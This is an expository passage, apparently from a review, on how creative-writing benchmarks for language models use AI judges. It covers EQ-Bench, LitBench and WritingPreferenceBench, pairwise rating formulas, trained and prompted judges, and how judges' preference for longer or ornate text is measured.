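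Repeating the verdicts makes a rating more precise, within limits. Motwani and colleagues, who ran Creative Writing v3 on their trained models, sampled the judge seven times in a separate evaluation of their own, which would cut random, independent errors to 38% of their original size. Because repetition can't settle pairs on which good readers disagree, they treat Elo differences as indicators of relative quality, not exact measurements.

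### Rubric scores for longer stories

EQ-Bench has a separate leaderboard, Longform Writing, for multi-chapter pieces. Its rubric has twelve dimensions. Six are strengths: nuanced characters, emotional engagement, a compelling plot, coherence, well-earned lightness or darkness, and faithfulness to the prompt. The other six are faults: weak dialogue, telling instead of showing, lack of surprise, amateurishness, purple prose, and forced poetry or metaphor.

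Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, applied this rubric to whole stories instead of chapters. They had trained a small model, POLARIS-9B, to write fiction, and they used GPT-5.4 as the judge to compare it with other models on 180 prompts that asked for 1,000 to 12,000 words. They gave all twelve dimensions equal weight because EQ-Bench's formula could reward catastrophic failures.

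Most models scored lower as the requested length rose. Between the prompts requesting the shortest stories and those requesting the longest, Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 54.5 to 30.3 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 from 80.8 to 77.0, while the score for human-written stories rose from 72.0 to 77.1. Each length group had its own prompts, so differences between the prompts may explain part of these changes.

The judge did not know how long each story was supposed to be, and some models kept their scores up by writing much less. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore also calculated an adjusted score, which multiplies quality by the ratio of actual to requested length (or the inverse, if the story is too long). Applying this to the average results for requests of 8,000 to 12,000 words gives approximately:

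| Model | Longform rubric score | Length written ÷ length requested | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0 | 0.94 | 72 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57.7 | 0.36 | 21 |
| POLARIS-9B | 54.3 | 0.72 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.7 | 0.82 | 38 |

Multiplying each story's score by the fraction of the requested length it reaches moves Gemma from second place to last. Neither order is wrong, since the first suits someone who wants good prose at any length and the second suits someone who needs a story of 10,000 words. But multiplication assumes that a story at half the requested length is worth half as much, which would undervalue a complete and well-made short story.

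The same study shows how far rubric scores and pairwise ratings can differ. On EQ-Bench's 32 creative-writing prompts, POLARIS-9B was seventh of fourteen models by rubric score and third by pairwise comparison, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judges also differed. GPT-5.4 gave the rubric scores, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the pairs and had also supplied the reward for training POLARIS-9B. The researchers point out that Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro below POLARIS-9B, so self-preference can't explain the result. But POLARIS-9B had been trained to score well with Gemini 3 Flash, which would produce the same jump.

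A small human study somewhat supports this suspicion. In the pairwise ranking, POLARIS-9B led Qwen3.5-27B by about 150 points, which corresponds to winning about 70% of comparisons. Two annotators read both models' answers to 60 prompts without knowing which model wrote which, and they preferred POLARIS-9B 51% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Some of those prompts came from another benchmark and asked for non-fiction, so the comparison is not exact.

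### Judgemark and the ability to separate models

A ranking is only useful if the judge can tell the models apart. EQ-Bench tests this with Judgemark, a benchmark for judges. In the original version, every judge scores the same creative writing, produced in advance by 19 models. With 19 pieces per model and 36 criteria per piece, a judge gives almost 13,000 scores. The prompt also contains an exemplar response for comparison.

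The Judgemark score is the average of four components, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Two are correlations, Pearson and Kendall, between the judge's ranking of the 19 models and the rankings from EQ-Bench's emotional intelligence scores and LMArena votes. The other two measure how well the judge separates the models. One is the standard deviation of the models' average scores, and the other is the F-statistic from an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between models with the scatter of scores within each model.

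A simple case shows why the spread is not enough. Suppose two judges each give three models average scores of 5, 6 and 7 over 19 pieces per model. Within each model, the first judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second judge's 2. Both judges spread the models equally, but F is 76 for the first and 4.75 for the second, and only the first could place a model reliably from a few stories.

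A judge can separate models well by measuring something other than quality. One that only counted adjectives would have a high F-statistic if some models used many more adjectives than others. The correlations with the two outside rankings are supposed to guard against this, but neither ranking comes from people who read these pieces. Both mostly reflect how capable a model is in general, so a judge that places stronger chatbots higher will correlate well with them, whether or not its scores reflect the quality of the fiction.

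The original formula also doesn't measure stability, which is whether a judge repeats its scores on a second run. An unstable judge would make the ranking change from one run to the next. EQ-Bench warns that results vary between runs because each model contributes so few pieces. A stable judge is not necessarily a good one, however, since Beluga-13B consistently disagreed with human raters.

### Thurstone ratings and the Mazur benchmark

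Lech Mazur's creative-writing benchmark asks every model to write a short story using the same required elements, such as a character, an object, a motivation and a tone. In version 1, according to Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, seven language models scored each story on 16 questions about its craft and its use of the ten required elements. The result was the mean score, on a scale from 0 to 10.

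Averaging seven judges' scores makes the result less dependent on one judge's preferences. The shared ingredients and similar lengths also make the stories easy to compare. But a large part of the score depends on whether the story uses its ingredients well, and a capable model that does this every time can't improve on that part.

The benchmark now ranks models by pairwise comparison. Epoch AI describes version 1 as the last to use absolute grades, but *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with about 18 questions that still averages the graders' scores. The change was probably a response to the problem that ended EQ-Bench's version 2, since a judge comparing two stories has to choose one even when it would score both 8 or 9.

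The benchmark's main rating follows a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. Thurstone assumed that a judge's impression of an item equals its true quality q plus a random error that follows a bell curve. The chance that A beats B is then

P(A beats B) = Φ((qA − qB) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. If A is better by exactly s, it wins 84% of the time. Bradley-Terry uses a logistic curve of almost the same shape, so the two methods usually give similar orders when they use only wins and losses.

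Thurstone's assumption also gives a natural way to use margins, because a margin is a noisy measurement of qA − qB. Suppose model A beats B by 2 points on average, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2. No set of qualities fits all three results, since the first two imply that A should beat C by 3. The least-squares fit gives A a quality of 1.33, B −0.33 and C −1. The fitted margins are 1.67, 0.67 and 2.33, each a third of a point from the observed one.

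Margins help most when one model wins every time, because a win-only rating can't distinguish ten narrow victories from ten large ones. But margins also reflect how emphatic the judge is. If a judge gives five plus signs whenever a story contains a vivid metaphor, a margin-based rating counts all five, while a win-only rating records a single win.

### Percentiles among human novels

Ratings such as Elo compare models only with each other, while *WebNovelBench* (2025) compares them with human writers, using more than 4,000 Chinese web novels. A program extracts a synopsis from the human text, including its main characters, plot and important scenes. Each of 24 models then writes a story from the synopsis, and a judge scores the human and machine texts on the same eight dimensions of narrative.

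The benchmark combines the eight scores using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that varies most from text to text. This means no one has to decide how much plot should count relative to dialogue. If each pair of dimensions had a correlation of 0.7, this sum, called the first component, would weight all eight scores equally and account for 74% of the total variation, so replacing them with one number would lose little information.

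But the weights come from patterns in the judge's scores, which may not match what readers care about. If seven of the dimensions rise and fall together while originality varies independently, the first component will give originality almost no weight, even if readers value it most. And if the judge forms one general impression and repeats it under eight headings, the analysis will show a strong common factor that exists only in the judge's scores.

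The last step turns the combined score into a percentile. A model that scores higher than 3,200 of 4,000 novels is at the 80th percentile. Percentiles are easy to understand, and adding a new model doesn't change the other models' positions. But they compress differences at the top. If the novels' scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of half a standard deviation moves an average writer from the 50th percentile to the 69th, but moves a writer at the 98th only to the 99th. Model-text preference also distorts percentiles, because a judge that scores machine prose too high will rank every model too high among the human writers.

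The word "novel" in the benchmark's name describes the reference texts better than the test. Most models' outputs averaged between 800 and 1,200 words, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote considerably more. A high percentile means a model can turn a synopsis into a scene about as well as a web novelist, by this judge's standard, but it is not evidence that the model could sustain the plot for hundreds of chapters.

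### Whether EQ-Bench favours good writing

Surge AI, whose own business is human evaluation, says that EQ-Bench scores are "often negatively correlated with good creative writing". It attributes this to "many frontier labs" but doesn't name them or give data for the correlation.

Surge's rival leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, uses the professional writers' blind comparisons described earlier. The writers judged overall quality and eight narrower qualities, including humour, truthfulness and whether the model understood the user's unstated wishes. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the top three places. Adding a new model requires paying experts for another round of reading. The prompts include business documents and emails to landlords as well as bedtime stories, so the overall ranking doesn't measure fiction writing alone.

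Surge's best evidence is the pair of stories in the style of Rita Mae Brown. Its expert counted four metaphors in the first five sentences of story A and found the result incoherent. The expert also objected that the story ends years after college, although the prompt was about starting college. Several human judges unanimously preferred B. EQ-Bench's judge strongly preferred A and gave it four plus signs for following instructions.

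The verdict also shows a weakness in how EQ-Bench penalises ornate prose. The judge rated B as less wordy and less overloaded with poetry, but these are only two of the nine criteria. Even if it had given B the maximum of five plus signs on both, A would still have had 28 of the 38 plus signs, or 74%. The penalty has little effect if the judge rewards the same metaphors under originality, atmosphere and writing quality.

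Surge's second example is less convincing. The prompt asked for a text message on behalf of an angry mother, and EQ-Bench's judge preferred a stiffly formatted reply, partly for its "world and atmosphere". That is a poor verdict, but the rubric is meant for stories. Surge also chose both examples, and a few bad verdicts can't establish a negative correlation across models.

Independent evidence mostly contradicts the strong form of the claim. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests marketing ideas, gave EQ-Bench's judging prompt to three models and compared their rankings with human ones. Across three kinds of task, the nine correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.63 and averaged 0.37. This agreement is weak, and the paper recommends using such judges only as a coarse filter. The result may not apply to fiction, because marketing ideas are very different from stories.

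Correlations with general ability provide another check. Schapiro and colleagues found that EQ-Bench's creative-writing ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. For LMArena's creative-writing ratings, which come from human votes, the figure was 0.87. Two measures that both follow a third this closely can't be unrelated. If x and y have correlations a and b with the same third measure, the correlation between x and y must be at least

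ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With correlations of 0.77 and 0.87, the minimum correlation between EQ-Bench and ordinary voters is 0.36. This calculation assumes the same models throughout. Schapiro's figures come from overlapping but different sets, so the true minimum could be somewhat lower, but a negative correlation is still very unlikely.

Expert readers might rank the models differently, since they and ordinary voters can prefer opposite texts. The high correlations also suggest that both leaderboards largely measure general ability. Mazur's benchmark had a correlation of only 0.47 with MMLU-Pro, possibly because it measures something more specific to writing or because its scores are noisier.

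Independent work supports Surge's criticism about ornate prose. When Rajendhran and colleagues rewarded a model for the strengths in their own story rubric, it began to write systematically purple prose, and they had to add a penalty for overwrought language. Human annotators still found the finished model's language too heavy. A judge can therefore rank models of widely different ability in roughly the right order, yet still favour whichever of two good models overwrites more. That preference could decide the order near the top of a leaderboard, where the models are closest.

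## Prompted and trained judges compared

EQ-Bench and Mazur's benchmark both use prompted judges. A developer who has enough human verdicts can train a judge on them instead. LitBench compared the two kinds of judge on short stories. The best trained judges agreed with readers' votes on 78% of pairs, and the best prompted judge on 73%. WritingPreferenceBench seems to contradict LitBench about which kinds of judge work and whether a judge should reason before it answers.

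### From Reddit votes to pairs of stories

LitBench draws its stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post prompts, other users reply with stories, and readers upvote the stories they like. Fein and colleagues paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with more upvotes as better. Nobody compared the two stories directly, so the ranking is inferred from votes.

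Raw vote counts are a poor guide to quality, so the researchers filtered them. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes and 50 words, and could have at most 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. The gap in votes had to be at least 25% of the winner's total, so a story with 10 upvotes could lose only to one with 14 or more. The winner also had to be the later of the two posts, so that it had won despite having less time to collect votes. The researchers then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won about equally often.

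The filters left 43,827 training pairs, with stories posted before 2023, and 2,480 test pairs, with stories from 2023 onwards. To check the filters, the researchers trained a judge with one billion parameters on 395,000 pairs matched without regard to posting time. Its accuracy levelled off at 65%, below that of the same model trained on the much smaller filtered set. The comparison slightly favours the filters, because the test pairs had passed through them too.

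Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories to see what voters preferred. Winning stories often had a twist or a surprising joke. One winner, written for a prompt that allowed only 50 words, describes a singer bowing to thunderous applause, then has her reach for the shampoo. Losing stories tended to be dry or confusing, but grammatical errors rarely set them apart from the winners.

The researchers also trained a simple model on 32 automatically extracted features of the stories, and it predicted the winner 61.2% of the time. Detailed inner thoughts and emotional reflection raised a story's predicted chance of winning, while sustained first-person narration and long passages of world-building lowered it. Some of these preferences are probably common among readers of fiction, but a judge that penalised world-building would be a bad choice for judging fantasy novels.

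### How the two trained judges work

A Bradley-Terry judge is a language model with an added final layer that returns a single number, the story's score r. During training, the model scores both stories in a pair, and the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) is the chance, under the Bradley-Terry formula, that the chosen story wins. If the model scores the chosen story 2 points higher, that chance is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores it 2 points lower, the chance is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training changes the model's weights to reduce the loss. The size of the gradient on the scores is proportional to one minus the predicted chance, so the pair in the wrong order has about seven times as much influence as the pair in the right order.

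A generative judge takes both stories in one prompt and outputs a single token, "A" or "B". Its loss is −log of the probability it gives to the correct letter. Fein and colleagues shuffled the order of the stories so the model couldn't learn to favour the first or second one. They also trained a version that writes out its reasoning before the letter. They used distillation, training the model to imitate explanations generated by GPT-4.1.

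The generative judge can compare details of the two stories directly. The Bradley-Terry judge scores each story separately, so it can't make that comparison, but it needs less computation and its scores can't produce a cycle of preferences.

### Results on LitBench

| Judge | Type | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Bradley-Terry | Trained | 78% |
| Qwen 7B, answers "A" or "B" | Trained | 78% |
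| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 73% |
| Generative judge that reasons first | Trained | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 70% |
| o4-mini | Prompted | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Prompted | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Prompted | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Prompted | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | 58% |

With 2,480 pairs, the margin of error is a little under two percentage points, so the five-point gap between the best trained judge and the best prompted judge is unlikely to be due to chance. The differences among the prompted judges that scored around 70% are too small to rank them reliably. Small open models scored only 56 to 60% when prompted, so training improved models of this size by about 20 points. The generative judge that answered directly did about as well with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters as it did at larger sizes.

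Some of the trained judges' advantage comes from training on tens of thousands of examples of what r/WritingPrompts users like, while the prompted judges had only instructions. The researchers tried six prompts, using three to ask which story was better written and three to ask which would get more upvotes on Reddit. They then used the best prompt for each family of models. A prompted judge's score may therefore also depend on how much it has learned about Reddit, and a judge could predict upvotes well without being good at judging literary quality.

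It is also unclear how much judges could improve beyond 78%, because LitBench has no human ceiling: no group of readers judged the same pairs. Some votes also reflect things outside the text, such as an author's existing following, which could help a late post overtake an early one.

The prompted judges in LitBench date from early 2025 or before. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on the same pairs, but only open models of modest size, which scored between 57% and 70%. The highest score, 69.8%, came from UltraRM-13B, an older scoring model. Gemma 3 12B reached 69.6% after training on LitBench pairs mixed with mathematics, code and safety data. This is well below the specialised judges' 78%, which suggests that a judge needs a large share of relevant examples in its training data. These results don't show whether the strongest models of 2026 have caught up with the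 specialised judges. Any test of those models would also need to account for the possibility that their training data included the stories, and perhaps the votes.

### How far a LitBench judge carries over

The LitBench pairs contain only human writing, but judges are mostly used on text written by language models. To test their Bradley-Terry judge on such text, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The judge picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain compared the two. Between 10 and 13 people read each pair.

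The workers chose the judge's favourite 56.4% of the time, which is a weak result for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories. With 400 to 520 votes, the margin of error is four or five points, or more if votes on the same pair tend to agree. Low agreement among the readers, like that among the general readers in the MFA study, could also explain part of the result.

In the 2025 preprint, Fein and colleagues gave the split as 57% to 41% and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories. The published version gives no figure for Claude, so the study is not good evidence that a trained judge beats a prompted one on machine-written fiction.

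In the published version, the researchers also ran their best judge on a harder test, five sets of pairs from *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* that consist largely of edited drafts of model-written text. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them, close to guessing, and 67% on the fifth. The 47% score was on the set from *Art or Artifice?*, the study with stories from *The New Yorker*.

LitBench therefore supports only the claim that a small model trained on a community's votes can predict that community's votes on short human stories better than a large prompted model from early 2025. A publisher with its own readers' ratings could reasonably try the same method. But a high LitBench score is not evidence that a judge can assess machine-written text or satisfy professional editors. LitBench's longest stories have about 1,500 words, so it also can't show whether training would help a model judge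 whole books, as Yang and Jin tried to do with NovelCritique.

### WritingPreferenceBench

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts written by language models. The pairs cover eight genres, including fiction, poetry, scripts, advertising and functional documents. Chen and colleagues later reused 263 of the pairs in LongJudgeBench.

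The benchmark is meant to test taste rather than the ability to spot mistakes. Two creative-writing instructors drafted the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them, and 20 models each wrote five answers per task. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for serious errors or for ignoring the prompt. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training on a shared rubric, then scored the rest from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the answer was creative and publishable, and a 2 meant it was competent but predictable. A pair of answers entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

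The researchers tested seven trained judges and fourteen prompted ones. None had any training on the benchmark's own data. Averages and ranges calculated from the published scores are:

| Type of judge | Number | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, returns only a score | 4 | 52% (47–63%) | 53% (51–56%) |
| Trained, reasons before answering | 3 | 67% (57–82%) | 62% (50–73%) |
| Prompted | 14 | 55% (46–69%) | 52% (42–63%) |

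These figures are much lower than LitBench's. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% on LitBench but 49% on the English pairs here, and o4-mini fell from 70% to 57%. On English fiction alone, DeepSeek-R1 scored 41%, so it usually picked the story the annotators liked less. Since the models were the same, the difference must come from the texts, the prompts or the human standard. Reddit voters reward twists and jokes, whereas the annotators used a rubric to reward originality and style. The models may also rank text less accurately when it resembles their own.

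In English, the preferred texts averaged 2.9 out of 3 and the rejected texts 1.6, so the pairs were not especially close in score. The preferred English texts also averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the designers describe the pairs as matched for length. A judge that favored longer text would therefore have had some advantage.

Some of the detailed results are unreliable. Two of the scoring judges, AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which is almost certainly a copying error. Ying and colleagues also emphasise that a judge can do very well in one genre and very badly in another, citing accuracies from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both figures come from Chinese poetry, where nearly all the scores are multiples of one eleventh. They correspond to two and nine correct answers out of eleven, and large swings are normal in a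 sample that small.

### Whether reasoning before the verdict helps

LitBench's trained generative judge dropped from 78% to 72% when it reasoned first. *Beyond Correctness*, by contrast, says that judging subjective writing well may require reasoning, because a judge that reasoned reached 81.8% while those that returned only a score averaged 52.7%.

The second comparison is between the best judge of one type and the average of another. The 81.8% is the score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. The other two reasoning judges scored 56.8% and 62.5%, and the best of the scoring judges, RM-Mistral-7B, reached 62.6%, about the same as the higher of the two. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports only 44.7% on the benchmark for another reasoning judge, RRM-7B. Among the prompted judges, Ying and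 colleagues found almost no relation between reasoning ability and accuracy (a correlation of 0.08).

The scoring judges were also at a disadvantage because their developers had trained them for other purposes. AceMath-7B, for example, was built to assess mathematics. LitBench's Bradley-Terry judge was trained on data from the same forum as its test, but it too fell to about 50% on most of the unfamiliar sets. Results from both benchmarks therefore indicate that a judge without relevant training does badly, but neither benchmark fairly compares scoring and reasoning judges on new material.

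How a judge learns to reason probably also matters. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested this on LitBench data in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter judge to answer directly, and it matched the Reddit votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts as labels to train smaller judges. An untrained 4-billion-parameter model agreed with the large judge 60.0% of the time. It reached 64.7% after learning to imitate a larger model's reasoning and 83.2% with reinforcement learning.

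Under the reinforcement method, the small judge wrote eight assessments of each pair, and training made those with the correct verdict more likely. The judge could find reasoning that worked for it, whereas imitation rewards text that resembles another model's reasoning, whether or not it leads to the right answer. LitBench used imitation, which may explain why reasoning hurt performance there. The RM-R1 judges learned through both imitation and reinforcement.

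The 83.2% is agreement with the large judge, however, and that judge is wrong about the votes on 21% of pairs. If the small judge departs from it equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, the small judge matches the votes on

0.79 × 0.832 + 0.21 × 0.168 = 0.69

or 69% of pairs. The true figure could be higher or lower, but the experiment doesn't establish that a reasoning judge predicts readers better than LitBench's 78%.

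Rewarding only the verdict can also reinforce bad reasoning, because a judge with just two possible answers will often be right for bad reasons. Li and colleagues tried to correct this with EnGRICH, which uses critiques written by people to train a second model to list the points a good assessment should cover. The judge earns extra reward for covering them correctly. On LitBench, Gemma 3 12B scored 67.0% before training, 66.7% after reinforcement on verdicts alone and 69.6% with EnGRICH. Yet a method that trains on preferences without rewarding the quality of the reasoning reached 69.3%, so better reasoning has at most a small benefit here.

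In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), generative judges exceeded 90% on mathematical reasoning, while judges that return only a score reached about 70%. A judge can check a proof line by line, but there is no similar procedure for deciding whether an ending is moving. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests judges on varied preferences, found that one generative judge did worse on writing (62.4%) than on reasoning (65.7%), while a leading score-only judge did slightly better on writing (67.7%) than on reasoning (65.9%). The paper suggests that longer texts with more variation in style may distract generative judges.

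There is less evidence on whether explaining their choices helps prompted judges of fiction. LitBench asked all of its prompted judges for explanations, so it has no direct comparison with judges that only gave an answer. Judges were right 14.8 percentage points more often when their explanations discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations made little difference. The link with plot may only mean that stories with an obvious difference in plot are easier to compare.

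### Accuracy and usefulness in training

A judge that agrees better with a fixed set of verdicts may still be worse for training a writing model. Raychev and colleagues used their small judges to train models that write stories. The writing model produced two stories for each prompt, the judge chose one, and the model learned to favour stories like it. The large judge then rated the results. Reasoning judges had been more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writing model trained with a judge that answered directly reached a higher peak rating during training than the one trained with a reasoning judge. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writing model than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

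Readers may not share the large judge's preference for these stories. Like the judges it favoured, it answers directly and belongs to the Qwen family, so it may miss the same flaws. A different Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred those from the writers with direct-answer judges in 42, about half. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so reasoning may not be the cause of the result.

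In one comparison, 94% of the stories by the writer trained with a direct-answer judge opened with the same line. A judge that sees only two stories at a time cannot penalise this, because the opening looks stale only to someone who reads many of them.

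## Bias towards longer and more ornate writing

A judge has length bias if it prefers longer texts more often than human readers do. Verbosity bias is a preference for extra words that add nothing. Suppose two copies of a story differ only in one sentence, which is "She locked the door" in the first and "She locked the door, turning the key in the lock so that the door was now locked" in the second. A judge that prefers the second copy has verbosity bias. If the extra words had instead revealed what she was afraid of, preferring the longer copy could be good judgement.

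Readers often prefer longer stories too, so a judge that favors them is not necessarily wrong. When Fein and colleagues first paired Reddit stories for LitBench, readers had given more votes to the longer story in 65.25% of pairs. A longer story has more room for its characters and for a twist, and some readers may also reward effort. A judge that picked the longer story in 65% of these pairs would choose it about as often as readers did, though it might do so in different pairs. One that picked it in 80% would have a length bias of 15 percentage points. LitBench has only short stories, so its figure can't show whether readers prefer a novel of 120,000 words to one of 80,000.

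### How LitBench balanced length

A program that only counted words would have been right on 65% of the original pairs. Two small prompted judges, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scored 58% and 60% on the finished test.

To prevent this, Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs into 100 groups by the difference in length between the winner and the loser, then removed pairs until the distribution was symmetrical. For example, if the winner was about 200 words longer in 130 pairs and about 200 words shorter in 70, they would remove 60 of the 130. Afterwards, picking the longer text gives the right answer only half the time, whatever the size of the gap. The drawback is losing at least 30% of the pairs, because the winner was longer in 65.25% of them and these have to be cut to match the other 34.75%.

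The researchers also trained a judge with one billion parameters on 1.03 million pairs that were matched by votes and posting time but not balanced for length. Its accuracy on the balanced test levelled off at 70%, below that of the same model trained on the balanced pairs, and it picked the longer story most of the time.

This judge had still learned something besides length, because judging by length alone gives 50% accuracy on the balanced test. If it was right on 90% of the pairs where the longer story won and 50% of the pairs where the shorter story won, its accuracy would be 70% and it would pick the longer story 70% of the time. With 70% accuracy, it could pick the longer story at most 80% of the time.

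Training on pairs that aren't balanced for length can exaggerate readers' preference for longer stories. When a judge can't tell which of two stories is better, it will be right most often if it always picks the longer one. A 65% preference among readers can therefore become a nearly 100% preference on the pairs that are hardest for the judge. The two training sets differed greatly in size, so length may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

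### Why judges and people prefer longer answers

Much of the research on why judges favour length uses chatbot answers instead of fiction. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses AlpacaEval, a set of 805 typical chatbot requests. A judge compares a model's answer to each request with a baseline model's answer, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins.

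Hu and colleagues proposed that the quality a judge perceives depends on the sum of two parts:

perceived quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, which is roughly how hard the answer is to predict from the request.

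In one test, GPT-4 was both writer and judge. An answer pasted three times in a row, which added length but no information, lost to the original more often than it won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also did badly when they contained about as much information as the original. But GPT-4 did reward answers that contained more information, preferring detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary answers to concise ones. A prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

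More information usually improves a factual answer, but it can spoil a story. A detective story, for example, is worse if it explains every clue as soon as it appears. A judge that prefers more informative chatbot answers could apply the same preference to fiction and penalise writers for leaving things unsaid.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' preference for length with that of human annotators, again on chatbot answers. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On average, twelve judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and the annotators in 60.2%. In judgments of overall quality, the gap was close to zero when the two answers differed in length by less than 25%, but 9.1 percentage points when one was at least twice as long as the other.

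The bias is clearer in pairs that annotators called ties. When the judge picked a winner in these pairs, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. A judge with no preference for length should do so about 50% of the time. The 68.7% excludes pairs that the judge also called a tie.

The bias also varied between judges. GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 11.3 points more often than annotators did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 2.8 points more often. On the English pairs, GPT-5 chose the longer answer 4.4 points less often than annotators did. A developer can't assume that a judge has the average bias, or even that its bias favours longer text. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that the longer answers also differed in content, so their results don't isolate verbosity bias.

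People can have a similar preference. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, studied practising lawyers who compared legal documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had prompted the model to write at three levels of quality, and the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. They then reversed the lengths in 300 pairs. They kept the best document in each pair and generated a new version of the weaker one, aiming for this many words:

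new length = 2 × length of the best document − old length of the weaker one

If the best document had 1,200 words and the weaker one 800, the new version of the weaker one would have about 1,600, making it longer than the best document by the same 400 words. When the same lawyers compared the pairs again, their preference for the best document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

Yang and colleagues separated the effect of length, L, from everything else that favoured the best document, Q:

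70.3% = 50% + Q + L

43.7% = 50% + Q − L

The solution is L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage. Within the margin of error, that share could be anywhere from about 43% to 94%. The estimate also assumes that the new versions differed from the old ones only in length, but some may have contained more useful analysis.

In this experiment, the lawyers' median time for a comparison was under two minutes, compared with almost five for scoring one document on a rubric. Yang and colleagues suggest that some of this speed may come from shortcuts such as choosing the longer text. The experiment tested neither fiction nor language models, but Reddit users who vote on stories may take the same shortcut. If readers do this, measuring length bias against human preferences has a weakness, because a judge that copies those readers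 would count as having no length bias even though it may still reward padding.

### Measuring a judge's length bias

A judge's overall accuracy can hide its length bias. Suppose that readers compare 300 pairs of stories, preferring the longer story in 200 and the shorter one in 100. A judge gives these results:

| Readers' preference | Pairs | Judge agrees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer story | 200 | 160 | 80% |
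| Shorter story | 100 | 44 | 44% |
| All pairs | 300 | 204 | 68% |

The judge is 80% accurate when readers prefer the longer story but only 44% accurate when they prefer the shorter one, which is worse than guessing. If the two groups count equally, its accuracy is 62%. A program that always picked the longer story would score 67% on all pairs and 50% with equal weighting. The judge is therefore barely better than that program on all pairs, but 12 points better with equal weighting.

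The judge picks the longer story in 216 pairs (72%), correctly in 160 and wrongly in 56. Readers pick the longer story 67% of the time, so the judge's length bias is about five percentage points. The same breakdown would also help with WritingPreferenceBench, where the preferred English texts were on average more than 70% longer than the rejected ones.

Counting pairs this way treats a gap of ten words like a gap of a thousand. A regression can take the size of the gap into account. One version adds a length term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

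P(judge picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + βd)))

Here d is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's length to B's, and β measures how strongly the judge responds to length. A program estimates the strengths and β together from the judge's verdicts. Setting d to zero then predicts how often A would win if the texts were the same length.

For example, suppose that A's strength is 0.2 higher than B's, β is 0.6 and A's stories are twice as long, so d is 0.69. The formula then gives A a 65% chance of winning. Setting d to zero lowers the chance to 55%. According to Hu and colleagues, Dubois and colleagues correct AlpacaEval in a similar way, by removing the length term from a regression, and the corrected win rate agrees better with human preferences than the original.

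For fiction, setting d to zero may overcorrect, because it also removes any preference for length that readers share with the judge. One can instead fit the same formula to readers' verdicts and use the readers' β in place of the judge's. If the readers' β were 0.4, A's chance of winning would be 62%.

The 300 pairs allow a simpler regression, which predicts whether the judge picks the longer story:

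log-odds of picking the longer story = β + γh

The variable h is 1 if readers preferred the longer story and −1 if they preferred the shorter one. The judge was 80% accurate in the first group and 44% accurate in the second, which gives a β of 0.81 and a γ of 0.57. If readers were evenly divided, h would be 0, and we would expect the judge to pick the longer story 69% of the time. If β were 0, the judge would be equally accurate in both groups.

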